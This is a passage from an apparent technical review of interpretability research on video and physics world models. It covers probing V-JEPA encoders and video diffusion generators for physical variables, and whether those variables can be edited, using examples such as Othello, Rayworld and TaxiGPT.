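There is also some evidence that a change of speed has a simple common effect. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, took 1,200 real clips and paired each with a half-speed copy, a mirror image and a reversed copy. They then measured how consistently each alteration moved the activations:

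$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[y\,d] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

where *d* is half the difference between a clip's activations and its copy's, and *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the change. If every clip moved by the same vector, κ would be 1. In the larger of two V-JEPA 2.1 encoders, speed had the highest value, 0.167, so most of the difference was specific to each clip. Yet a single direction averaged from only eight pairs identified the speed change in new clips with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a linear probe trained on all the training clips. Speed seems to have a small shared component that does much of the work.

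### Do heading and plausibility share anything?

A physics engine would use an object's velocity to judge whether its next position was possible. To look for this kind of reuse, Joseph and colleagues measured the principal angles between the subspaces (sets of directions) that their probes used for heading and for plausibility.

A pole leaning against a wall gives the simplest case. The floor is a two-dimensional subspace, the pole is a one-dimensional one, and the principal angle is the angle between the pole and its shadow directly below. At 60°, the overlap is cos² 60° = 0.25. For larger subspaces, one finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, records their angle, and repeats the search among the directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of *Q_A* and *Q_B* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the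 singular values of *Q_A*ᵀ*Q_B*, and the overlap is the sum of their squares divided by the dimension of *B*:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\dim B}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

Some overlap occurs by chance. If a pole pointed in a random direction in a room, its expected overlap with the floor would be 2/3, because the floor takes up two of the room's three dimensions. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the heading subspace takes up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace would overlap it by 13.3% on average. The plausibility subspace overlapped it by 12.9%, about the same as expected by chance, with an average angle of 69.1°.

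This does not rule out reuse, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that it does. An encoder could read the heading from one set of directions, compare it with what happens next, and store the result elsewhere. Also, two of the three kinds of violation involve an object vanishing or changing shape, which has little to do with its heading. A more direct test would remove the heading from the activations at layer 8 and check whether later layers could still distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

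They found a different connection in the attention heads. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some heads concentrate on patches that are close in space and time. V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into eight time steps of 14 by 14 patches. The researchers set the attention between nearby patches to zero in this zone, rescaled the remaining attention, and ran the probes again:

| Attention removed | Heading (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet label |
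|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

R² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Removing local attention damaged both abilities but barely affected labelling of still photographs. This is the study's most convincing causal evidence, because the researchers changed the network itself and found a selective effect.

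It is weaker evidence that the two abilities share one mechanism. Removing attention within three time steps reduced plausibility judgements almost to guessing but left most of the information about heading. The combined removal did nearly the opposite. If both abilities depended on the same computation, they would probably fail together. Removing attention within three time steps also affects 44 of the 64 possible pairings of time steps in an eight-step clip, or 69%. Removing an equal amount of distant attention would show whether nearby patches matter more than distant ones.

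### One ball or several?

The prediction about objects is hard to test with one ball. Once the encoder has computed the ball's heading, it can spread it to every patch, because the heading could not belong to any other object. With two balls, the encoder would have to represent which heading belongs to which ball.

Joseph and colleagues also tested CLEVRER, a set of videos in which several coloured shapes move and collide. They trained a probe for each object, and the readings improved at about the same depth as before. But the R² for individual objects reached only about 0.35, against 0.97 for the single ball. The encoder may represent the motion of several objects poorly, or it may represent each object's motion in different activations depending on where the object is, which a probe on averaged activations would miss. The second arrangement is close to what a physics engine would need,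 so the low R² doesn't rule out a representation of that kind. Someone auditing a self-driving car faces the same difficulty, because the car has to estimate the speed of the pedestrian ahead, not a mixture of everyone's speeds.

Joseph and colleagues studied only encoders that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, and encoders trained in other ways may give different results. The researchers mention a transformer trained on physical simulations, where changes along a few directions do have interpretable effects.

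### Direction coding in the brain

Primates represent motion in a similar way. Neurons early in the visual cortex respond to motion in a small part of the scene. Neurons in a later area, MT, pool these signals and respond to preferred directions over a wider region, with their preferences together covering all directions. In the encoders, too, heading is at first tied to particular places and later becomes readable across the frame. The abstract of the conference version by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues calls such representations "brain-like".

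This comparison weakens the case against a physics engine in V-JEPA 2. The theory that people simulate physical events is about which quantities they use and how they combine them, and it doesn't require a separate neuron for each quantity. If a brain that codes direction across a population of neurons can run a simulation, finding the same kind of code in V-JEPA 2 doesn't rule out simulation there. The poor results on collisions and on IntPhys 2 are a better reason for doubt, since a general simulator should handle both. However, the network might also be encoding the scene incorrectly.

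An auditor can use a variable without settling this debate, because a probe needs only two outputs to report a heading, however many dimensions it draws on. For the single ball, the separate probe in the steering experiment was off by 4.9° on average before any steering. The greater risk is that the rest of the system doesn't use the information the probe can read. Kim and colleagues connected a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to a language model, trained the combination on captions and questions, and tested it on 540 three-choice questions about relative speed. A linear probe on the encoder's activations got 86.7% right, while the language model got 33.7%, no better than chance. After they added training clips with questions that could be answered only from the change between versions of a video, the language model got 92.8%. The probe's accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so it would not have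 warned an auditor that the first model was performing at chance.

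## Do video generators know more physics than they show?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the encoder's activations contained information about speed that was missing from the attached language model's answers. Some researchers suspect a similar gap in video generators, whose clips often break the laws of motion. The activations may contain the correct physics, which is then lost before the output. If so, an auditor could learn things from the activations that watching the clips would not reveal.

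### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. A separate network, the VAE (variational autoencoder), compresses clips into smaller grids of numbers called latents, and the generator learns to remove random noise from them. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise. At each step a transformer takes the noisy latent *Z_t*, where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), along with a text prompt or some opening frames. In a common version, it outputs a velocity *v*, which gives the direction and rate at which each number should change. The sampler moves the latent a little that way and repeats, and finally the VAE's decoder turns the latent into frames. Each step also yields an estimate of the finished latent, on the assumption that the rest of the path is straight:

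$$\hat{Z}_1 = Z_t + (1 - t)\,v(Z_t, t)$$

For example, if one number in the latent is 0.3 at *t* = 0.2 and its velocity is 0.5, its estimated final value is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Decoding the estimate for the whole latent gives a preview of the clip. At any step, a researcher can attach a probe to the noisy latent, the activations after any transformer block, or the estimated final latent.

### Accurate only within the training range

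Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided, or fell after a horizontal launch. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million clips, and the main models from 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the simulator's. For constant speed, they found:

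| Clips | Average velocity error |
|---|---|
| True clips (error of the measurement itself) | 0.010 |
| Small model, 30,000 training clips, familiar range | 0.022 |
| Large model, 3 million training clips, familiar range | 0.012 |
| Large model, 3 million training clips, outside that range | 0.427 |

More data and larger models did not reduce the error outside the training range. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, gives two examples. One model was trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. Given the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse. Another model, trained on blue squares and red balls, turned a blue ball into a blue square. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a law. This explanation fits the blue ball well but the reversing ball less well,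 because the training example closest in velocity would be a fast ball moving right, so the model must have matched the clips by something else.

The models did better when a test recombined familiar elements. In a harder simulation with several kinds of object, training on 60 combinations instead of 6 cut the share of implausible clips on unseen combinations from 67% to 10%.

These were small models trained on drawings, but tests of large generators give similar results. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski et al., 2026) reviews about a dozen benchmarks and finds that generated clips look plausible but fail closer inspection.

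### Physics in the activations

Kang and colleagues judged their models by output alone because they considered the internal knowledge inaccessible. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues tried to access it by training a probe. They needed activations for clips already labelled as possible or impossible, but a generator normally produces only its own clips, so they ran the sampler backwards. Starting from a labelled clip's latent, they subtracted the velocity at each of 100 steps until they reached noise, recording the activations of every transformer block along the way.

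They did this for three generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, on IntPhys and on InfLevel, a benchmark that also covers gravity and solidity. Linear probes classified each clip individually. Halfway through denoising, the probes on WAN averaged 81.27% over the two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large. All three generators beat both tested sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE. The best blocks were 60 to 75% of the way through the generators, and WAN's reached 88.90%. The generators had no lead on the harder IntPhys 2, where every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

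The generators' ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 may come partly from averaging over blocks. Joseph and colleagues found that the first third of V-JEPA 2's blocks score close to chance. If a third of the blocks score 50% and the rest 82%, the average is about 71%. The generators may average higher only because more of their blocks carry the signal. Punzo and colleagues also compared encoders with generators and found V-JEPA strongest.

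WAN has the narrowest activations of the three generators. Esmati and colleagues suggest that a narrow network has less room for texture and so represents physics more cleanly, which would be encouraging for finding a compact state. But the three networks differ in many other ways, and the widest did best on IntPhys 2.

Esmati and colleagues support their claim of hidden knowledge with several further results:

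- Probes on the VAE latent scored 50%, so they conclude that the transformer constructs the signal itself.
- On the falling-ball clips of Kang and colleagues, probes recovered the initial velocity with an R² of 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two generators.
- When they ran WAN backwards in 20 large steps instead of 100 small ones, the clip could still be reconstructed with little loss, but the probes fell from 82% to 57%. The signal seems to depend on following the path that the model would take.
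- Adding noise to single blocks during generation made the resulting clips look less plausible to the probes. In WAN the most sensitive blocks were 3 to 5, although block 22 was the easiest to read.

This is good evidence that the generators process physical information, but not that they represent more physics than their videos show. The accuracy figures come from benchmark clips run backwards, not from the generators' own faulty clips. The impossible event was already in the clip, so the probes show that a generator's activations help to recognise a violation, much as an encoder's do. Recognising an error doesn't imply being able to generate a correct version, just as people can often spot a mistake in a drawing of a bicycle without being able to draw one correctly.

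Kneifl and colleagues probed larger generators for continuous quantities, using 200 simulated clips for each of three scenarios. They added noise to each clip's latent and ran the transformer once. Gravity and launch angle were much easier to read from the activations than from the input. Even with the cleanest input they tested, the gap in R² between the two was 0.40 to 0.69. They too conclude that the transformer constructs physical information that its input does not supply. The information was concentrated around the moving object, where probes on 1 to 2% of the patches did better than probes on the average of all patches. In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, patches all over the frame carried the ball's heading.

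### The model's own estimate as the baseline

Both studies compare the activations with the input. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that a claim of hidden knowledge needs a different comparison, with the model's estimate of the finished sample. The estimate is what the model "shows" at that step, and the model computes it from the same activations. If the prompt *u* enters only at the input, then for any property *y* of the finished sample

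$$I(y;\hat{Z}_1) \;\le\; I(y;a,Z_t) \;\le\; I(y;Z_t,u)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another and *a* stands for a layer's activations. By the left-hand inequality, the activations and the noisy input together always carry at least as much about the outcome as the estimate does, so in this sense every diffusion model knows at least what it shows. By the right-hand one, the activations can't carry more than the input. Gravity, for instance, must be present in the clean latent that Kneifl and colleagues probed, because the decoder can turn that latent back into a clip in which anyone could measure the fall. Their linear probe failed to extract it, and the transformer made it easier to extract.

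Ghorbani therefore asks how much a layer adds to an equally careful reading of the estimate:

$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate} + \text{layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate})$$

The main experiments use networks that generate human movement as joint positions instead of video, so balance and falling can be calculated directly from the output. Ghorbani recorded 9,000 motions from two versions of a network called MDM and from another called MotionDiffuse, then added further runs with many jumps. The aim was to find hidden knowledge and use it to stop bad samples early. For one version of MDM, a fifth of the way through denoising, the scores were:

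| Property of the finished motion | Calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Body in flight (AUC) | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.428 |

AUC is the probability that a readout ranks a frame in flight above one on the ground, so guessing gives 0.5. The first two columns of scores exaggerate how much more information the layers contain than the estimate, because they compare a trained probe with an untrained calculation. When Ghorbani trained a readout of the estimate in the same way, adding a layer's activations improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01 in all three models. To check that the method could detect such a small gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the activations,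 worth 0.005 in R² for balance, and the method detected it.

The fall rate of jumps is an exception. Early in denoising, MDM's middle and late layers added about 0.08 in R², and the gain appeared in both versions of the network. It shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and to below 0.02 by 60%. In MotionDiffuse it was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeats. So for part of the process, MDM's layers contain slightly more information about how fast a body will fall than its current estimate of the motion does. The gain has to vanish by the end, when the estimate becomes the finished motion.

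### Physics that a linear probe cannot see

Ghorbani also re-examined the claim that WAN's input contains no sign of plausibility. Ghorbani encoded 360 IntPhys clips with the Wan 2.1 VAE, averaged each latent over space and time, and fitted a linear classifier, which scored at chance, as Esmati and colleagues had reported. Ghorbani then divided the frame into a 4×4 grid, calculated the absolute change in each cell from one time step to the next, and fitted a linear classifier to those changes. It picked the possible clip in 77.9% of pairs, or 79.6% with the original grid values added.

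A small invented example shows why taking the absolute value matters so much. Suppose that one number in the latent is 1 when a ball is visible and 0 when it isn't, and that each clip has two moments:

| Clip | Before | After | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball stays (possible) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No ball (possible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball vanishes (impossible) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball appears (impossible) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

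A linear probe multiplies the two numbers by weights *w₁* and *w₂* and adds the results. The scores of the two possible clips add up to *w₁* + *w₂*, and so do those of the two impossible clips. No choice of weights can therefore score both possible clips above both impossible ones, even though the absolute difference between the two numbers separates them. So chance accuracy from a linear probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

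The transformer probably still contributes. When the classifier had to judge clips one at a time, it reached 62.1%, well below the 81.27% that Esmati and colleagues report for WAN's transformer, though their figure also covers InfLevel. Ghorbani tested only the latent and did not measure what WAN's layers add to WAN's own estimate, an experiment Ghorbani calls the natural next step. The near-zero gains for balance and flight come from much smaller networks that never handle pixels, and a large video generator could behave differently.

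### What an auditor may infer from a high score

A high probe score shows that a simple readout can recover information about the scene from a generator's activations at a given layer and denoising step. An auditor can rely on that readout only for scenes like those used to train it. Kneifl and colleagues tested their probes on scenes with a new background, object shape, number of objects or camera angle, using ten clips from each new scene to correct the scale. The median R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0, a drop that would have been hard to predict from Open-Sora's scores on the original scenes.

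The auditor can't infer that the generator will produce correct motion, or that the activations hold anything missing from the output. A good test would be to generate clips of slow balls until one reverses, then read its velocity at every denoising step, both from the activations and from the decoded estimate. If the activations still indicate rightward motion when even a careful reading of the estimate shows the ball moving left, the generator has information that it doesn't use. If both change direction at the same step, reading the estimate is enough.

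Checking previews also requires no training. In the version of MDM above, a rule that flagged any motion whose estimate showed a floating body after 20% of denoising was right 80% of the time and caught 59% of the motions that ended up floating. An auditor can also test whether a generator distinguishes possible from impossible events without using a probe. *LikePhys* (2025) tests whether the generator assigns a higher likelihood to the possible clip in matched pairs from 12 simulated scenarios. A probe is worth the extra work when it predicts failures that a careful check of the preview misses. The case for using one would be much stronger if editing the variable it reads also changed the motion in the clip.

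## If a physical variable can be read, can it also be changed?

An auditor can run a counterfactual test by changing a network's internal representation of a car's speed and checking whether the planned braking distance changes accordingly. This requires the variable to be editable, meaning that changing it inside the network produces the output that the new value should produce. Decodability, which is how accurately a probe can recover the variable from the activations, is not enough. Suppose the auditor sets the internal speed to 10 m/s and the planned distance stays the same. The planner may be ignoring speed, or the edit may have missed the activations that the planner uses. The auditor can't distinguish between these explanations from a good probe score alone.

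Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured whether physical variables could be read and whether they could be changed in the same networks. They trained transformers on small artificial worlds and kept the simulators that had produced the data. They could therefore edit the true state and run the simulator forward one step to find exactly what an edited network should predict.

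### A board game and a world of discs

In Othello, two players place tokens on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The network receives only the list of moves and predicts the next one. Each move in the training games is chosen at random from the legal moves, so a perfect predictor gives each legal move the same probability. An edit flips the colour of one token after 20 moves, which changes the set of legal moves.

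*Emergent World Representations* (2022) edited an Othello network's internal representation of the board and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that a linear probe can read the board if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. There were early signs that a board that can be read can't always be edited effectively. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe worked even on a one-layer network, but Brodjian and colleagues cite the same paper as reporting ineffective edits in shallow networks.

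The second world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a wedge-shaped area. An observer at the narrow end sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. Each frame is a row of these 128 numbers. The observer never sees depth directly, but a distant disc covers fewer rays and one disc can hide the other. The simulator's state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of both discs. An edit moves one disc to a random free spot without changing either disc's velocity.

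All the main networks were transformers with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, and they differed only in their input and output layers. Each closed at least 99% of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction can't explain the edits that failed.

### Three editors and two scores

Let *z* be the network's activations at some layer and *s*\* the state that the experimenter wants. The simplest editor, pseudoinverse injection, starts from a linear probe *f*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b* and computes

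$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - f(z)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the change needed in the probe's output. Multiplying it by the pseudoinverse *W*⁺ gives the smallest change in the activations that produces that change in output. At α = 1, the probe's output equals the target exactly.

Gradient steering uses a small nonlinear probe instead. It takes 100 small steps that each reduce the probe's error *L* relative to the target:

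$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z L\big(f_{\text{MLP}}(z),\, s^*\big)$$

It then repeats the edit at every later layer, which is useful because a network can undo an edit. In one case from *Emergent World Representations*, the experimenters flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the sixth layer restored its old colour.

The third editor does without a probe. A separate network *g*, the inverse map, learns to go from simulator states to activations, and its output replaces the activations at one layer:

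$$z^* = g(s^*)$$

None of the three learns from the outputs that its edits should produce.

Brodjian and colleagues then compared the network's prediction after the edit with two frames from the simulator, one with the edit and one without it. Let *d*₁ be the prediction's root-mean-square distance from the frame with the edit and *d*₀ its distance from the frame without it, both measured only where the two frames differ. The Edit Index is

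$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{d_0 + d_1}$$

It is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one. A second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output:

$$\text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\text{prediction after the edit},\ \text{edited world})}{\text{RMSE}(\text{prediction without the edit},\ \text{edited world})}$$

A score of 0 means the edit was no better than doing nothing, and 1 means a perfect match. An editor counts as successful if it reaches an Edit Index of 0.4 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.25. For Othello, the same formulas compare probabilities over the board's cells.

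### Readable in both worlds, steerable in one

The table gives each editor's Edit Index at its best setting, next to the score of the linear probe, where 1 is a perfect reading:

| World | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, place next to own colour | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
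| Othello, place next to own colour, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

In standard Othello, all three editors work. In standard Rayworld, the probe reads the discs' state well, but the linear edit scores only −0.10. After that edit, the predicted frame is about as far from the edited world as from the unedited one, and the Edit Fidelity is 0.04, even though at α = 1 the position decoded by the probe is exactly the one the experimenters intended. The inverse map scores +0.59, so some activations do make the network draw the disc in its new place, but editing with the probes doesn't produce them.

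The Othello variants show even more clearly why probe scores are unreliable guides to editability. With standard placement and no flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard, and a token's colour depends only on its cell. Even a probe on an untrained network reads this board perfectly, yet no editor can change it. An auditor who ranked the four Othello networks by probe score would put the least editable one first. In Rayworld, too, the nonlinear probe scores 0.945 on an untrained network, close to the 0.973 it scores on the trained one.

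A failed edit doesn't prove that a variable can't be edited either. In the third variant, the inverse map failed when the experimenters fitted it on all time steps, but a map fitted only on step 20 reached +0.86. That map also worked at nearby even-numbered steps but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player moves. An auditor who had tried only the map fitted on all steps would have wrongly concluded that the variable couldn't be edited.

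### One edit worked through

An invented example shows that a position can be perfectly readable and still hard to change. Suppose a network's activations are an image of the next frame, with one number for each of five rays, and a stationary disc lights one ray. With the disc at ray 2, *z* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A linear probe with weights *W* = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and bias *b* = 3 reads every position correctly. For this *z*, it gives −1 + 3 = 2.

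To move the disc to ray 4, the reading must rise by 2. The squares of the weights add up to 10, so *W*⁺ is *W* divided by 10, and the edit is

$$z^* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) + \alpha\,(-0.4, -0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4)$$

| Edit | Resulting frame | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| α = 1 | (−0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| α = 2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.4, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |
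| α = 5 | (−2, 0, 0, 1, 2) | +1 | −1 |
| Inverse map | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | +1 | 1 |

At α = 1 the probe reads 4, but the disc is still at ray 2, slightly dimmed. At α = 5 rays 2 and 4 are both correct, which gives a perfect Edit Index, but the rest of the frame is badly wrong. Brodjian and colleagues therefore use a second score, Edit Fidelity, and report the highest Edit Index among settings where Edit Fidelity is at least zero. By that rule the linear edit scores −0.2 in this example, close to the real result in Rayworld.

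The linear edit fails because no single direction in the drawing corresponds to "further right". Moving the disc requires switching one ray off and another on, and the two rays depend on where the disc starts and ends. A probe with a separate output for each position would avoid this problem, because changing its reading from "ray 2" to "ray 4" changes only those two outputs. Similar probes helped in a version of Rayworld with only five rays, where the experimenters grouped positions that look alike into 14 bins and trained probes to predict the bin. The Edit Index rose from +0.14 to +0.51 for the linear edit and from −0.10 to +0.60 for gradient steering. With 128 rays and thousands of bins, both editors still fell short of success.

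### What the inverse map writes

There is good evidence that the Rayworld network's intermediate activations contain a picture of the next frame. When Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations after each block straight to the output layer, a rough version of the frame appeared after block 3 and most of it after block 5. The inverse map improves over the same blocks, with an Edit Index of −0.23 at the input, +0.44 after block 3 and +0.59 after block 6. The map therefore turns the eight numbers of the simulator's state into a partial picture of the next frame, which the remaining blocks complete.

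In the Othello network, the inverse map works only after blocks 4 and 5, where the network seems to have compressed the list of moves into a representation of the board. When the experimenters stopped the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves, the predictions hardly changed, as expected if those blocks use only the board representation.

Two controls help to judge the map. In Rayworld, copying in the average activations of the ten most similar training examples gives an Edit Index of only +0.33, so the map does more than memorise training examples. But it misses much of what could be written into the network, since copying in the activations from a run on a fully redrawn history gives +0.91.

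The most sobering control for an auditor replaces the last three input frames with redrawn ones and doesn't edit the activations. It gives +0.63, about as good as the inverse map, so an auditor who can redraw the video could run the same counterfactual without looking inside the network. The inverse map is more useful where nobody can redraw the footage convincingly, but it replaces all of the layer's activations at the latest time step. A change in the output therefore doesn't show whether the network has a separate variable for position or for speed.

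The edit also fades quickly. In a test on 32 cases, the Edit Index was +0.61 on the first frame and −0.63 on the next, because the transformer attended to the original frames and relied on them. To make an edit last, the experimenters had to rewrite the history frame by frame, using the inverse map and the network's own predictions.

### Why good prediction doesn't require a simulator's state

The causal states of computational mechanics, which group together histories with the same predicted future, suggest why a network that predicts almost perfectly might not keep the simulator's variables. Where the future also depends on inputs *u* from outside, such as the camera's viewpoint, two histories *x* and *x*′ share a causal state when their predictions agree for every possible input:

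$$x \sim x' \iff P(o_{\text{future}} \mid x, u) = P(o_{\text{future}} \mid x', u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proved that for processes without inputs, the causal states are the simplest summary of the past that predicts as well as possible, and that they are unique. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extended the theory to processes with inputs. Any other summary that predicts equally well must make all the distinctions the causal states make, and may make more.

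The simulator's state is one such summary, so the causal states can be coarser than it but never finer. Othello without flipping is the extreme case. A network needs to represent which cells are full, but it never needs to represent a token's colour separately, because the cell determines the colour. Changing a token's colour creates a situation that the training data don't cover, so there is no correct output. A larger network wouldn't help, because prediction is already close to optimal.

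Brodjian and colleagues hypothesize that the same explanation applies to Rayworld. If two positions light the same rays now and in every later frame, telling them apart doesn't improve prediction, so the network need not do so. This is probably only part of the answer, because linear edits also did poorly in two variants where nearly every position leads to different frames and the causal states should therefore be almost as fine as the simulator's. In one variant, shading made the brightness of every lit ray depend on the disc's exact position. The linear probe's score rose to 0.962, but the linear edit scored only −0.09. In another, five observers watched from different sides, and the probe scored 0.979 and the edit +0.02. The theory specifies which distinctions a network must keep, but not how it represents them. In the invented example, the number 4 and a drawing with ray 4 lit carry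 the same information, but only the number is easy to edit.

### Withholding the viewpoint

If this reasoning is right, a network should keep a more useful state when it can't know in advance which view it will have to draw. To test this, the experimenters rendered each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the current frame before it learned the next viewpoint, and then draw the next frame using only what it had stored. For discs seen through eight rays, the Edit Index changed as follows:

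| Training | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Unknown viewpoint, network uses only its stored state | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Unknown viewpoint, network can look back at all frames | −0.79 | −0.61 |

Both edits now meet the standard for success, and the network was trained without position labels. The result fits the theory, because causal states become finer when more futures are possible. It also fits the simpler idea that a partly rendered image from one viewpoint is useless when the next frame may need a different viewpoint. With 128 rays the scores rose less, to +0.20 and +0.14, and neither edit succeeded.

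The last row matters most for existing video models. Transformers can usually look back at earlier frames, so there is little pressure on them to form a compact state. But a car's future steering commands are also inputs the network doesn't receive in advance. Brodjian and colleagues expect that training a model to predict under many possible actions would create the same pressure as an unknown viewpoint.

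### Other edits, judged by other tests

Published claims of steering are hard to compare because each uses a different test of success. The weakest test is in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. The experiment trained a linear probe on VideoMAE to distinguish possible from impossible events. It then took the probe's weights *w* as a direction and added it to every patch:

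$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

At α = 5 the probe classified every test clip as impossible, and at α = −5 it classified every clip as possible. But the same probe had supplied the direction for the edit, so an edit at the probe's own layer changes its score by α‖*w*‖ regardless of what the network does with the change. The paper also reports that edits after layer 5 have no effect, and concludes that the physics is located at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, so later edits could not have affected it. Edits at earlier layers did reach the probe through the network's own processing, which is slightly better evidence. Even so, the probe was right on only about 70% of clips before any edits, and the encoder produces no video that could be used to check the result. Joseph and colleagues checked their edits of heading with a separate probe, which is a stricter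 test but still doesn't test the output.

A transformer such as Walrus, which is trained on physical simulations, produces output that can be checked. Joseph and colleagues mention interpretable effects for a model of this kind, but these meet a looser standard than the one in Rayworld. A stricter test would run a conventional simulation from the edited conditions and measure how closely the model's output matched it.

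In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) judged their edits by the network's behaviour. Their network, TaxiGPT, learned to predict a taxi's turns from random drives through Manhattan. It received a start, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction *u*. To move the taxi's represented position from intersection *X* to intersection *T*, they added 1.5*u_T* and subtracted 1.5*u_X*. Both intersections were one turn from the destination but required different turns. They counted an edit as a success if the network then predicted the correct turn from *T*.

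The edit succeeded in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when it used the directions of random intersections and none without an edit. With directions taken from linear probes, it succeeded in at most 59%. Adding and subtracting directions may work so much better here than for Rayworld's continuous positions because an intersection, like a cell in Othello, is one of a fixed set of alternatives.

TaxiGPT also shows what an auditor can learn from a successful edit. Earlier researchers had seen it make impossible turns and concluded that it had no coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. But the map's thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so on long and unusual drives the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere. Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections that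 allow the same turns are represented by similar directions in activation space. When the experimenters strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of drives without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The impossible turns often came from losing track of the current position on an accurate map, which the network's behaviour alone had not revealed.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, asked whether a single edit can change a whole future. They used a recurrent network, which carries its state forward instead of rereading the past. It tracked two colliding objects from noisy measurements of their motion, not from video, and its training included examples with altered velocities. They recorded how 1,024 velocity changes altered its 192 hidden numbers and extracted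 the main directions *U* of these differences. To make a new edit, a linear formula calculated the amounts *c* from the current physical state and the requested change:

$$z^* = z + Uc$$

After this one edit, the network ran on its own for 12 steps, and its trajectory had to match the simulator's. Four was the smallest number of directions tested that worked. Two of three newly trained networks passed in full. The third fell short on drives without collisions, where 71% of its edits met all the criteria. Random changes of the same size failed, as did edits aimed at the wrong object.

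The four directions are not a four-variable state. The edits covered four velocity components, two for each object, so the number of directions may reflect which edits were requested more than how the network works. Liu and Chen also estimate that less than 3% of an edit's effect remains within the four directions after one step, with the rest spreading through the other hidden numbers. The directions are useful for making a change, but an auditor who monitored only those four would lose track of it almost at once.

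They then tried to edit position, using shifts of up to 0.2 units. The predicted trajectories passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks, but they also passed after a random change and after no change. Without those controls, the position edit would have looked like a success.

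## Can a network be built so that its physical state is readable?

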